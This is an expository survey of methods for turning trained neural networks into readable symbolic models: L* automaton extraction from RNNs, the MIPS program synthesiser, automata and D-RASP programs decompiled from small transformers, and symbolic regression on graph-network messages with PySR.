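*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton that accepts or rejects strings, and it needs answers to two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether a given string is acceptable. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton is right, with a counterexample if it is not. L\* assigns two beginnings of strings to the same state until some continuation leads to different answers. In the example above, "1" and "111" stay in the same state because every continuation gives the same answer for both.

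Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, and then trace it and the L\* automaton in parallel. When the two disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. If the network contradicts the L\* automaton, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one. Even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network on a string the method never tried.

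In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 180 RNNs trained on randomly generated languages. In every setting where the networks were perfect on test data, the automata agreed with them perfectly. An older method cuts every dimension of the hidden state in half, which creates 2⁵⁰ regions for even the smallest of these networks. It often ran out of time after finding tens of thousands of states, with the automaton still incomplete.

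The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method could not produce a usable model of this network. The last automaton it built had 134 states, and agreed with the network on the training examples at a rate close to chance.

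### How MIPS turns a network into a program

An automaton with hundreds of states is hard to read because it lists every transition separately. A program can replace many transitions with one formula. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automatically writes such programs in Python.

MIPS trains its own networks and looks for the smallest one that can do the task. Five numbers define a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the two networks that compute *f* and *g*. They allow about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks by simplicity. Starting with the simplest, it moves through the ranking in increasingly large steps and trains five networks at each size it tries, until one gets every answer right on 65,536 test examples. It then searches back towards the simplest size that still works.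 A hidden state of one number was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks in the paper, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers. To output the number from *k* steps earlier, the network needed a hidden state of *k* + 1 numbers, one for the current input and one for each of the *k* inputs before it.

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose the update is linear:

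$$h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b$$

For any invertible matrix *A*, the network's outputs stay the same if one stores *Ah* instead of *h*, replaces *W* by *AWA*⁻¹, *V* by *AV* and *b* by *Ab*, and multiplies the stored state by *A*⁻¹ before computing the output. Training arrives at one of these equivalent versions more or less by accident, so MIPS can replace it with a simpler one.

MIPS does this in five steps. The first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes the later arithmetic more stable. The second chooses *A* so that the numbers in the hidden state affect each other as little as possible (the Jordan normal form of *W*). The third uses the remaining freedom in *A* to simplify how the input enters. The fourth moves constants out of the update if they affect only the output. The fifth rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

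Michaud and colleagues demonstrate these steps on a network that adds up the last five numbers. Without the steps, the program has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and most updates mix several variables. With them, one variable takes the new number, each of the others takes its neighbour's old value, and the output is the sum of all five. Both programs are correct, but only the second is easy to understand.

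### From hidden states to bits and integers

MIPS next runs the network on its training examples, records the hidden states and groups them into clusters. The clusters may represent bits if their number is a power of two, or whole numbers if they lie on a regular grid.

The grid is easiest to see with a hidden state of one number. Suppose the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. Each position is then a whole number of steps from a common starting point:

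$$1.7 = 0.2 + 1.5 \times 1 \qquad 3.2 = 0.2 + 1.5 \times 2$$
$$6.2 = 0.2 + 1.5 \times 4 \qquad 7.7 = 0.2 + 1.5 \times 5$$

MIPS can therefore replace the four positions with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The position for 3 is empty because no training example led there. With longer hidden states, the grid has several directions and may be skewed, so MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells. Because real clusters are slightly blurred, MIPS tries different tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data.

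The starting point and direction of a grid are arbitrary, so some programs contain strange constants. For example, the program for repeating the current number stores 99 minus the number, then subtracts that value from 99.

Once every hidden state has a label made of bits or integers, *f* and *g* become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them. For bits, one formula that always works lists every input combination that gives 1. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries all formulas of up to six symbols, using a solver from the symbolic regression program AI Feynman.

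### Binary addition

In one task, a network added two binary numbers, receiving one pair of digits at a time, starting with the lowest. About 10,000 of its recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. Four clusters can represent two bits, and there are 4! = 24 ways to label them 00, 01, 10 and 11. MIPS tried all 24 and kept the labelling that gave the shortest program.

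In that program, one bit is the output and the other is the carry, as in addition on paper. If *x* and *y* are the new digits, *z* is the output and *k* the carry, the update rule is

$$z_i = (k_{i-1} + x_i + y_i) \bmod 2$$

$$k_i = 1 \text{ if } k_{i-1} + x_i + y_i \geq 2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Adding 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, takes three steps:

| Column | Old carry | Digits | Total | Output | New carry |
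|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the highest digit down, the output is 100, which is 4. Engineers know this procedure as the ripple-carry adder.

Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for checking proofs about code, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. A computer could also have tested all of the roughly one million such pairs. The proof applies only to the program, and the evidence that the network behaves the same way still comes from the recorded examples.

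Each combination of the program's output and carry variables corresponds to one cluster of the network's hidden states. Past symbols can affect an RNN's future outputs only through the hidden state, so an analysis that covers the whole hidden state cannot miss another pathway. This makes the program more faithful than DeepRED's rules, which record only correlations between layers. However, the program matches the network only at the level of whole steps. The formula for the carry describes the result of a step, but not the multiplications and additions the network uses to compute it.

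The labels are less certain than the clusters, because the four clusters also correspond one to one to the possible column totals, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program that stored the total and computed the output and carry from it when needed would match the network equally well. The clusters' parallelogram arrangement is some evidence for two separate bits, but MIPS chose its labels by program length, not by shape.

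MIPS generated another program for the task of outputting 1 when both current digits are 1, which requires no information about earlier digits. Yet the program has two state variables and a formula with six alternatives. When the current digits differ, one variable depends on whether the previous two digits were both 0. This difference never affects an output, so no query could reveal it, and L\* would merge the two states. If the clusters are right, MIPS has found an unused distinction by looking inside the network, but the program is more complicated as a result.

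### Results on 62 tasks

The benchmark has 62 tasks on short lists of bits or integers, and MIPS solved 32 of them. A task counts as solved if the program always gives the right answer. In the version published in the journal *Entropy*, Michaud and colleagues also list the kind of formula they expected each task to need.

| Expected formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as the sum of recent numbers | 18 | 17 |
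| Logical, on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas on integers | 27 | 5 |
| None that MIPS could find | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the successes are therefore linear, and many differ only slightly from one another. Six add up the last n numbers, with n from two to seven, and five return the number n steps back, with n from one to five. Outside this group, small changes to a task could make the method fail. It solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

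Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, with example lists and three attempts at each. It solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed. GPT-4 Turbo's results were erratic. It found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Language models have become far better at programming since then, so the comparison does not reflect current models. Even at the time, the researchers wrote that their benchmark could not show MIPS to be better than any language model, only that MIPS could solve some tasks that one language model had missed.

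They describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. A person looking at that table could guess the formula and ignore the bad entries, but MIPS accepts only formulas that fit every entry. In other cases, the network did not use separate states at all. For example, networks that reported the most common digit so far stored a continuously varying quantity, which MIPS cannot represent.

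Network size also limits MIPS, because the method tries every labelling of the clusters. There are 24 labellings for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so larger networks would need a different way of choosing labels.

### Errors that MIPS cannot reproduce

Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy, because they wanted to test whether learned algorithms can be turned into code, not whether RNNs can learn them. MIPS has therefore only been shown to work on networks with no known mistakes. The researchers also judged each program by comparing its answers with the correct ones rather than the network's.

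This makes no difference on the test examples, because a network that is always right gives the same answers as the task. On other inputs, the network's answers can differ from the correct ones. The email network was also perfect on its test set, but it accepted "25.net". A program that correctly recognised email addresses would have counted as a success under the MIPS rule while hiding that error. That is an advantage for someone who wants a working program, but it removes the most useful information for someone who wants to know how a particular network will fail. The 32 solved tasks are therefore evidence that networks can contain short, readable algorithms, but they do not show how well MIPS would describe a network that has learned something slightly wrong.

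### Automata from transformers

Transformers process all the symbols together, and each position can draw directly on any other. They have no hidden state that they update from symbol to symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, dealt with this by training an RNN to imitate a transformer, including the activations from which the transformer computes its answer. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable strings.

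| Strings to accept | Transformer's accuracy | RNN's agreement with transformer | Automaton's agreement with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s later | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Odd number of 1s | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The automata were generally accurate when the transformer had learned the task, but the results are hard to interpret when it had not. For divisibility by 3, the automaton had about 30 states, although three are enough, one for each remainder. Zhang and colleagues take the size as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences. But the automaton disagreed with the transformer on almost a third of the strings, and some of its states may come from the intermediate RNN.

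The last row is probably not a success, even though the automaton agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time. The RNN agreed with the transformer only half the time, so the automaton must disagree with the RNN it came from on about half the strings. The most likely explanation is that the transformer and the automaton both gave almost every string the same single answer. A transformer that did this would be right about 50% of the time on a balanced test set, as this one was.

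In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue that the intermediate RNN is unnecessary. They treat the transformer's activations just before the output as its state and apply an extended version of L\* directly. This produces Moore machines, automata that can give each state any label instead of only "accept" or "reject". They trained one-layer transformers on sequences of 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of 100. Across six simple languages, with three transformers each, the method recovered exactly the intended machine from 17 of the 18 transformers.

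For strings with an odd number of 1s, it also recovered the intended machine in two of three cases, but the machine was misleading because these transformers were reliable only on sequences shorter than those in training. Over the last ten positions of the long test sequences, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time. The search for counterexamples starts with short strings, where the transformers did compute the right answer.

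Adriaensen and Maene then trained transformers only on acceptable strings. In some languages, a single wrong symbol makes a string unacceptable, whatever follows. An automaton represents this with a "garbage state" that it can never leave. The training data contained no examples of this state. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the extracted machine was the intended one without its garbage state, so it accepted every string. On the last ten positions of the test sequences, the transformers were right 0% of the time and the machines agreed with them 100% of the time. Here, unlike in the MIPS benchmark, a small symbolic model accurately reproduced a network that had learned the wrong rule.

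Even an exact match of this kind is less faithful to a transformer than to an RNN. The states can correspond to regions of the transformer's activations, but the transitions between them do not correspond to any step it performs, because it computes each state from the whole string at once. Programs in RASP avoid this mismatch because the language's operations imitate those of a transformer.

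## Programs from small transformers

After adapting L\* to recurrent networks, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed the RASP language in *Thinking Like Transformers* to do for transformers what finite-state machines do for RNNs. Five years later, another group used a dialect of RASP to turn ordinary trained transformers into short programs.

### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which can be words, characters or numbers. It keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the input. The list starts as the sum of two learned lists, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each layer then adds its output to the list.

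Attention heads carry information from one position to another. To update position *i*, a head gives a score to that position and every earlier position *j*:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = y_i^T Q^T K\, y_j$$

Here *yᵢ* is the residual stream at position *i*, and *Q* and *K* are learned matrices. The head uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the streams at those positions, multiplies it by a third matrix, *V*, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. If almost all the weight falls on the previous position, for example, the head copies information about the previous token.

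After the heads, each layer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at each position into a score for every possible next token. The token with the highest score is the prediction.

### RASP

RASP models an attention head with two operations. *Select* marks the positions that each position should draw on, and *aggregate* averages a value over the marked positions. Like an MLP, an *elementwise operation* changes the value at each position without using values from other positions.

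A short program can check, at each point in the string "abaa", whether more than half of the letters so far are "a":

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | a | a |
| Elementwise: 1 for "a", otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Select: this position and all earlier ones | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Aggregate: average | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Elementwise: more than 1/2? | yes | no | yes | yes |

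RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count, for each character in a string, how many different characters occur as often as that one. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled those of a RASP program for the task. However, they had trained it to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as the right answers, so the experiment does not show what ordinary training produces.

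*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. The reverse, decompiling trained weights into a program, is harder because ordinary training does not keep the weights close to RASP's operations. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this problem by designing a modified transformer that is interpretable by construction.

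Research on length generalisation gave some reason to expect short programs in ordinary transformers too. Some transformers keep working on inputs longer than any in their training data, while others fail immediately. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. This would make sense if the networks had learned such programs, since the same program works at any length. But the existence of a short program for a task doesn't show that the network uses it.

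### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) investigate whether networks actually use such programs. They first rewrite a transformer in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect in which *select* gives graded scores instead of yes/no marks and *aggregate* turns those scores into weights with softmax, as real attention does.

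The rewriting is mostly a matter of multiplying out brackets. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position *i* is *Etᵢ* + *Ppᵢ*, where *tᵢ* records which token is there, *pᵢ* records the position, and *E* and *P* hold the learned lists for tokens and positions. The attention score is then

$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^T\, Q^T K\, (Et_j + Pp_j)$$

which expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first of them is

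$$t_i^T \,(E^T Q^T K E)\, t_j$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If the tokens are letters, the entry in row "q" and column "u" is the amount that a "q" at the current position adds to the score of an earlier "u". A reader can't interpret *Q* and *K* on their own, but the rows and columns of this matrix are labelled with tokens, whereas the weighted sums in the exact decision trees had no such labels. The size of the matrix depends on the number of tokens in the vocabulary, not on the width of the network.

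In later layers the stream has more terms, such as "the tokens that the second head of layer 1 collected". D-RASP has a separate variable for each term.

Layer normalisation prevents this expansion. Before each group of heads and each MLP, a transformer subtracts the average of the numbers in the stream and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms at once, so the brackets no longer multiply out. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the standard deviation with a constant barely changes the network's outputs. They prove that the D-RASP program always gives the same outputs as the transformer when this assumption holds exactly. For real networks, they fit the constants and measure how much the outputs change.

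The resulting program grows exponentially with the number of layers. It starts with two variables, token and position. In a layer with four heads, each head makes its own averaged copy of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into a separate function of each variable then doubles that number. Over four layers, it rises from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a *select* line for every ordered pair of variables. The fourth layer therefore has 4 × 2,000² = 16 million *select* lines, nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines in the complete program.

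### Pruning and naming

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by putting a switch on each connection inside the network. Turning a switch off replaces the connection's value with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. An automatic search then adjusts the switches and constants to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. The search makes the usual trade-off between a surrogate's size and its disagreement with the network, but this surrogate consists mostly of parts of the network itself.

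The search starts with whole connections between heads and MLPs, and only later moves to single variables and single *select* lines. This order avoids writing out the 16 million lines.

Next, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with named primitives from a hand-written library. One primitive for *select* is "same symbol", a table with large numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Others are "previous position" and "every third position". A primitive for MLPs keeps only the largest entry of a list. If no primitive fits a table, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret what is left. Although the pipeline is automatic, people had to interpret most of the operations in the published programs, because primitives replaced 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the final projections onto output scores and 19% of the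 MLPs.

Decompilation succeeds if the program and the network give the same prediction at every trained position on at least 90% of inputs. This criterion is stricter for longer answers. It requires the two to agree on 90% of individual tokens when answers are one token long, but on about 99.9% when answers are 100 tokens long, if disagreements are independent.

Huang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it compares outputs, so it measures fidelity. There is some reason to call the programs faithful in the stronger sense too, because they are built from the network's own weights. But pruning shows only that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the output. The deleted parts may also have contributed, since the search can delete one of two heads that do the same job. The constants are also new, as are the single-variable MLPs, which the researchers fit to reproduce the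 network's outputs.

### The most frequent character

One task was to read a string of letters and output the most common one. In slightly simplified notation, the decompiled program is:

```
a1         = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
scores     = project(a1, same symbol)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the input is "banana", with a marker for the start and a separator after the last letter. At the separator, the first line averages over the eight positions, which gives a histogram of the input. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and gives the two markers nothing.

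| Symbol | Count | Share (a1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.375 | 3,750 |
| n | 2 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| b | 1 | 0.125 | 1,250 |
| Start marker | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Separator | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

Softmax turns scores this far apart into a probability of almost 1 for "a". The program has to exclude the markers because otherwise, in a one-letter string, the letter and the two markers would each have a share of one third.

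Huang and colleagues obtained this program from both a one-layer network and a four-layer network. The full translation of the one-layer network has 56 lines and that of the four-layer network has 16,201,616, and pruning cut both to three. Most of the lines in the longer translation exist only because the translation multiplies everything out, so the equivalence of the programs from two such different networks is better evidence than the size of the reduction. All ten networks that the researchers trained from different random starting weights also gave equivalent programs, although the connections left after pruning differed between them. The programs matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the four-layer network on practically all of them.

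### Copying and sorting

In another task, the network is given a list of distinct numbers followed by a separator, and has to reproduce the list. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just output 14. The program finds the next number in two steps.

First, every position collects the token immediately before it:

| Token | Start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | none | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 |

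Then the current position, which holds 14, selects the earlier position whose "token before it" is 14. That position holds 23, so the program outputs 23. At the separator, a special rule directs the program to the first number in the list, and when nothing is left to copy, a constant term makes it output an end marker. The method would fail if 14 occurred twice, because two positions would match and *aggregate* would mix their tokens.

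This mechanism is an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* includes a handwritten program for copying lists without repeats, and Huang and colleagues note that the decompiled program uses the mechanism that earlier work had predicted. All of the decompiled program's operations were primitives. It matched the network on 94% of inputs, which is puzzling. The program's accuracy rounds to 100% and the network was right on at least 99% of inputs in every range of lengths, so the two should agree about 99% of the time.

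The program for sorting a list of numbers is less tidy. Its *select* table is not in the library, but a reader can see from it that each number gives most weight to slightly larger numbers. After writing 9, the network therefore attends mainly to the next larger number in the list, and an MLP turns this preference into a definite choice. After writing the largest number, the network spreads its weights over the whole list, and the MLP converts the resulting average into the end marker.

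### Which networks gave programs

The study covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network had to list the symbols that could come next at each point. The researchers trained networks of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs.

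| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying lists with repeats, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and adding binary numbers. The addition network got only half of the inputs right, even at the lengths it was trained on. The RNN that MIPS turned into a ripple-carry adder had an easier version of the problem, because it received the digits in pairs, lowest first.

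The link between generalising and having a short program looks weaker in a second experiment. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups differed. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled, while on a task with three interleaved strings, none generalised but two could be decompiled. Some of these mismatches may be networks that narrowly missed a 90% threshold.

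Replacing a program's tables and functions with named primitives can also make it match the network less closely. For two of the networks whose programs appear in the paper, the match fell from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues think the failures reveal something about the networks. They argue that a network that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of rules for particular cases, so there is no short program to find.

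Some further tests support this. When the researchers only pruned connections and left layer normalisation unchanged, most of the failed networks still needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own outputs. The researchers also took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them on the short inputs alone. They could then decompile three of the networks, but not the other three, even though those three nearly always gave the right answers on the short inputs.

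The five formal languages where a network generalised but decompilation failed are harder to explain in this way. All five networks were right on every test input, up to 150 tokens, and all five failed because the method could not replace layer normalisation with constants. One of the languages consists of correctly nested brackets that are never more than three deep. Decompilation worked for the same language with maximum depths of two, four and twelve. The program for depth four takes a histogram of the string so far and allows another opening bracket if

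$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of start marker}$$

The start marker occurs exactly once, so this is equivalent to checking whether fewer than four brackets are open. Changing the 4 to a 3 would give a program for depth three. Another of the five languages contains all strings without "000", so a program for it only has to forbid a 0 after "00".

Short programs for these tasks therefore exist, and the networks behave as if they had learned them. The networks may still compute the answers in some messier way, or they may use layer normalisation as part of a simple method that D-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a program for this second reason, but say that this appears to be uncommon. With five cases among 14 languages, that is true only if most of these networks really have no short program, which has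 not been established.

Theory gives an independent reason to expect failure for one of the five languages, in which a string of 0s, 1s and 2s must contain a 0 and only 2s may follow the last 0. Earlier work showed that C-RASP, a more restricted dialect linked to length generalisation, cannot express this rule. The researchers suspect that the network did well on this language only because their test strings were too easy.

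A successful decompilation is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it produces a program that anyone can run and compare with the network. A failed attempt rules out only a short D-RASP program that this search could find, with layer normalisation held constant.

### Language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to language models, and they doubt that a whole language model could ever become a short program. Each of their networks learned a single task from artificial data, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and many different procedures from varied text. A program that reproduced a language model would have to contain all of these. Weiss and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that they did not expect anyone to implement a strong language model in RASP.

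The practical obstacles are also large. The formula that gives 16,201,616 lines for the four-layer network gives more than 10³² for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing these lines out, but the size of the tables is also a problem. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a single token-by-token table has about 2.5 billion entries, while the largest tables in the study have fewer than 25,000.

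It is more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular jobs. For example, induction heads in real language models do what the copying program does. Extracting such a program would require separating it from everything else the model computes at the same time, which the study did not attempt.

### Several programs for one network

More than one program may fit a successfully decompiled network. Pruning the same network with a different size penalty can produce a different program. Of 21 decompiled networks, ten gave the same program in every run that reached 90% agreement. For 17 of the 21, each run kept either all the connections in the published version, sometimes with extra ones, or a subset of them, so the runs differed mainly in how many connections they kept. The other four networks each had at least one run that dropped some of the published connections and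 kept others that the published version lacks.

Training can also change the program without changing the behaviour. One network learned to copy lists in which numbers could repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers could not, so it had to match the last two numbers it wrote to choose the next one. At step 3,300 of training, its program matched each of the two separately and added the scores, using only *select* and *aggregate*. The finished network was no more accurate, but its program used an MLP to combine three neighbouring numbers into one variable, with a separate entry for every possible triple.

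In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the general problem of when two interpretations are equivalent. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (a part of a network that does a task) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can describe several circuits. Sun and Toneva therefore compare all the networks that fit each interpretation. They build on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model describes a more detailed one, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

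Nobody can list all those networks, so the researchers estimate equivalence by sampling. They make a variant of a network by altering parts that do not affect the task, then check whether the original network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to a second network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer.

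Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so the transformers' outputs revealed little about which program each one ran. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting programs and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

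They then applied the measure to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this and models in the Pythia family use another. Average congruity was 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Within a family, it was high even between models of very different sizes, so an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one. The measure compares two networks without identifying the algorithm either one uses, so it cannot supply that explanation.

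## Equations from networks trained on physical data

An equation is the natural symbolic model for a network whose inputs are positions, masses and speeds, while a program suits a network whose inputs are letters or digits. Physics also makes the results easy to check, because researchers can train a network on data from a known law and see whether the extracted equation matches that law.

### How PySR finds a formula

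Cranmer (2023) describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression, in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR stores each formula as an expression tree. The top node of the tree for *m₂*Δ*y*/*r*² is a division. One branch below it multiplies *m₂* by Δ*y*, and the other multiplies *r* by *r*. The formula's complexity is the number of nodes, here seven, although users can make operations such as exponentials count for more.

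PySR starts with small random formulas and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. It draws a dozen formulas at random from a population and usually selects the one with the best fit. It then mutates a copy of that formula, for example by turning a division into a multiplication, altering a constant or adding a node. Occasionally it swaps branches between two selected formulas instead. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which helps prevent copies of an early success from taking over the population.

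After many rounds of mutation, PySR simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants by numerical optimisation. It doesn't simplify after every mutation, because a useless formula may be one step away from a useful one. For example, *x*·*x* − *x*·*x* simplifies to zero, but changing one *x* gives *x*·*x* − *x*·*y*.

The result is a list of the most accurate formulas found at each complexity. Longer formulas generally fit better, so PySR compares each formula *j* with the next simpler one on the list:

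$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

The loss is the formula's error on the data. A formula that halves the error with two extra nodes scores (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. PySR recommends the formula with the highest score.

Cranmer tested PySR on nine laws that scientists first found by fitting data, such as Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law. PySR found seven of them in all five trials, but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. A trial counted as a success if the right law was anywhere on PySR's list of candidate equations, so the test does not show how often choosing by score would have given the right law.

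### Messages between particles

In a system of many particles, each particle's acceleration depends on the positions and masses of all the others, which is too many variables to search for a formula directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore trained a neural network first and then fitted formulas to its parts.

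They used a graph network, which contains two smaller networks. The message function *φₑ* takes the properties of two particles and returns a short list of numbers, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle. The node function *φᵥ* then predicts the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties:

$$a_i = \varphi_v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi_e(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

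Here *vᵢ* holds the properties of particle *i*, such as its mass and position. Training compares only the predicted accelerations with the true ones, so the messages can contain any information that improves the predictions.

Physical forces also add up, and this restricts what the messages can be. Ignore mass for a moment, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the node function must turn the message *e₁* into the force *f₁*. With two neighbours, it must turn *e₁* + *e₂* into *f₁* + *f₂*. Therefore

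$$\varphi_v(e_1 + e_2) = \varphi_v(e_1) + \varphi_v(e_2)$$

which means that the node function is linear in the messages. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components (two on a plane, three in space), this linear function can be inverted. Each number in the message must then be a weighted sum of the force's components. If the message has 100 numbers, many different messages lead to the same force, and the individual numbers need not resemble forces at all.

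Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulations with four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. They compared unrestricted messages with messages kept small in three different ways. The middle columns of the table are for an inverse-square force in two dimensions.

| Messages | R squared between messages and true forces | Error in predicted acceleration | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
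|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.004 | 1.6 | 0 |
| As many numbers as dimensions | 0.993 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 0.990 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on information | 0.770 | 9.3 | 4 |

The first two networks predicted equally well, but only the one with small messages contained anything that looked like a force. A network can therefore predict well without containing a law that symbolic regression can find, even when a simple law generated the data.

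### Recovering an inverse-square law

Take two particles on a plane, with masses *m₁* and *m₂*, separated by Δ*x* horizontally and Δ*y* vertically. Gravity pulls the first towards the second with a force of *m₁m₂*/*r*², in units where the gravitational constant is 1. The horizontal share of this force is Δ*x*/*r*, so the horizontal component is *m₁m₂*Δ*x*/*r*³. Dividing by *m₁* gives the acceleration that the second particle causes, *m₂*Δ*x*/*r*³. A number in the message should therefore look like

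$$\frac{m_2\,(a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y)}{r^3} + c$$

with arbitrary constants *a* and *b*. The constant *c* can appear because every particle in training receives the same number of messages, so the node function can subtract the total.

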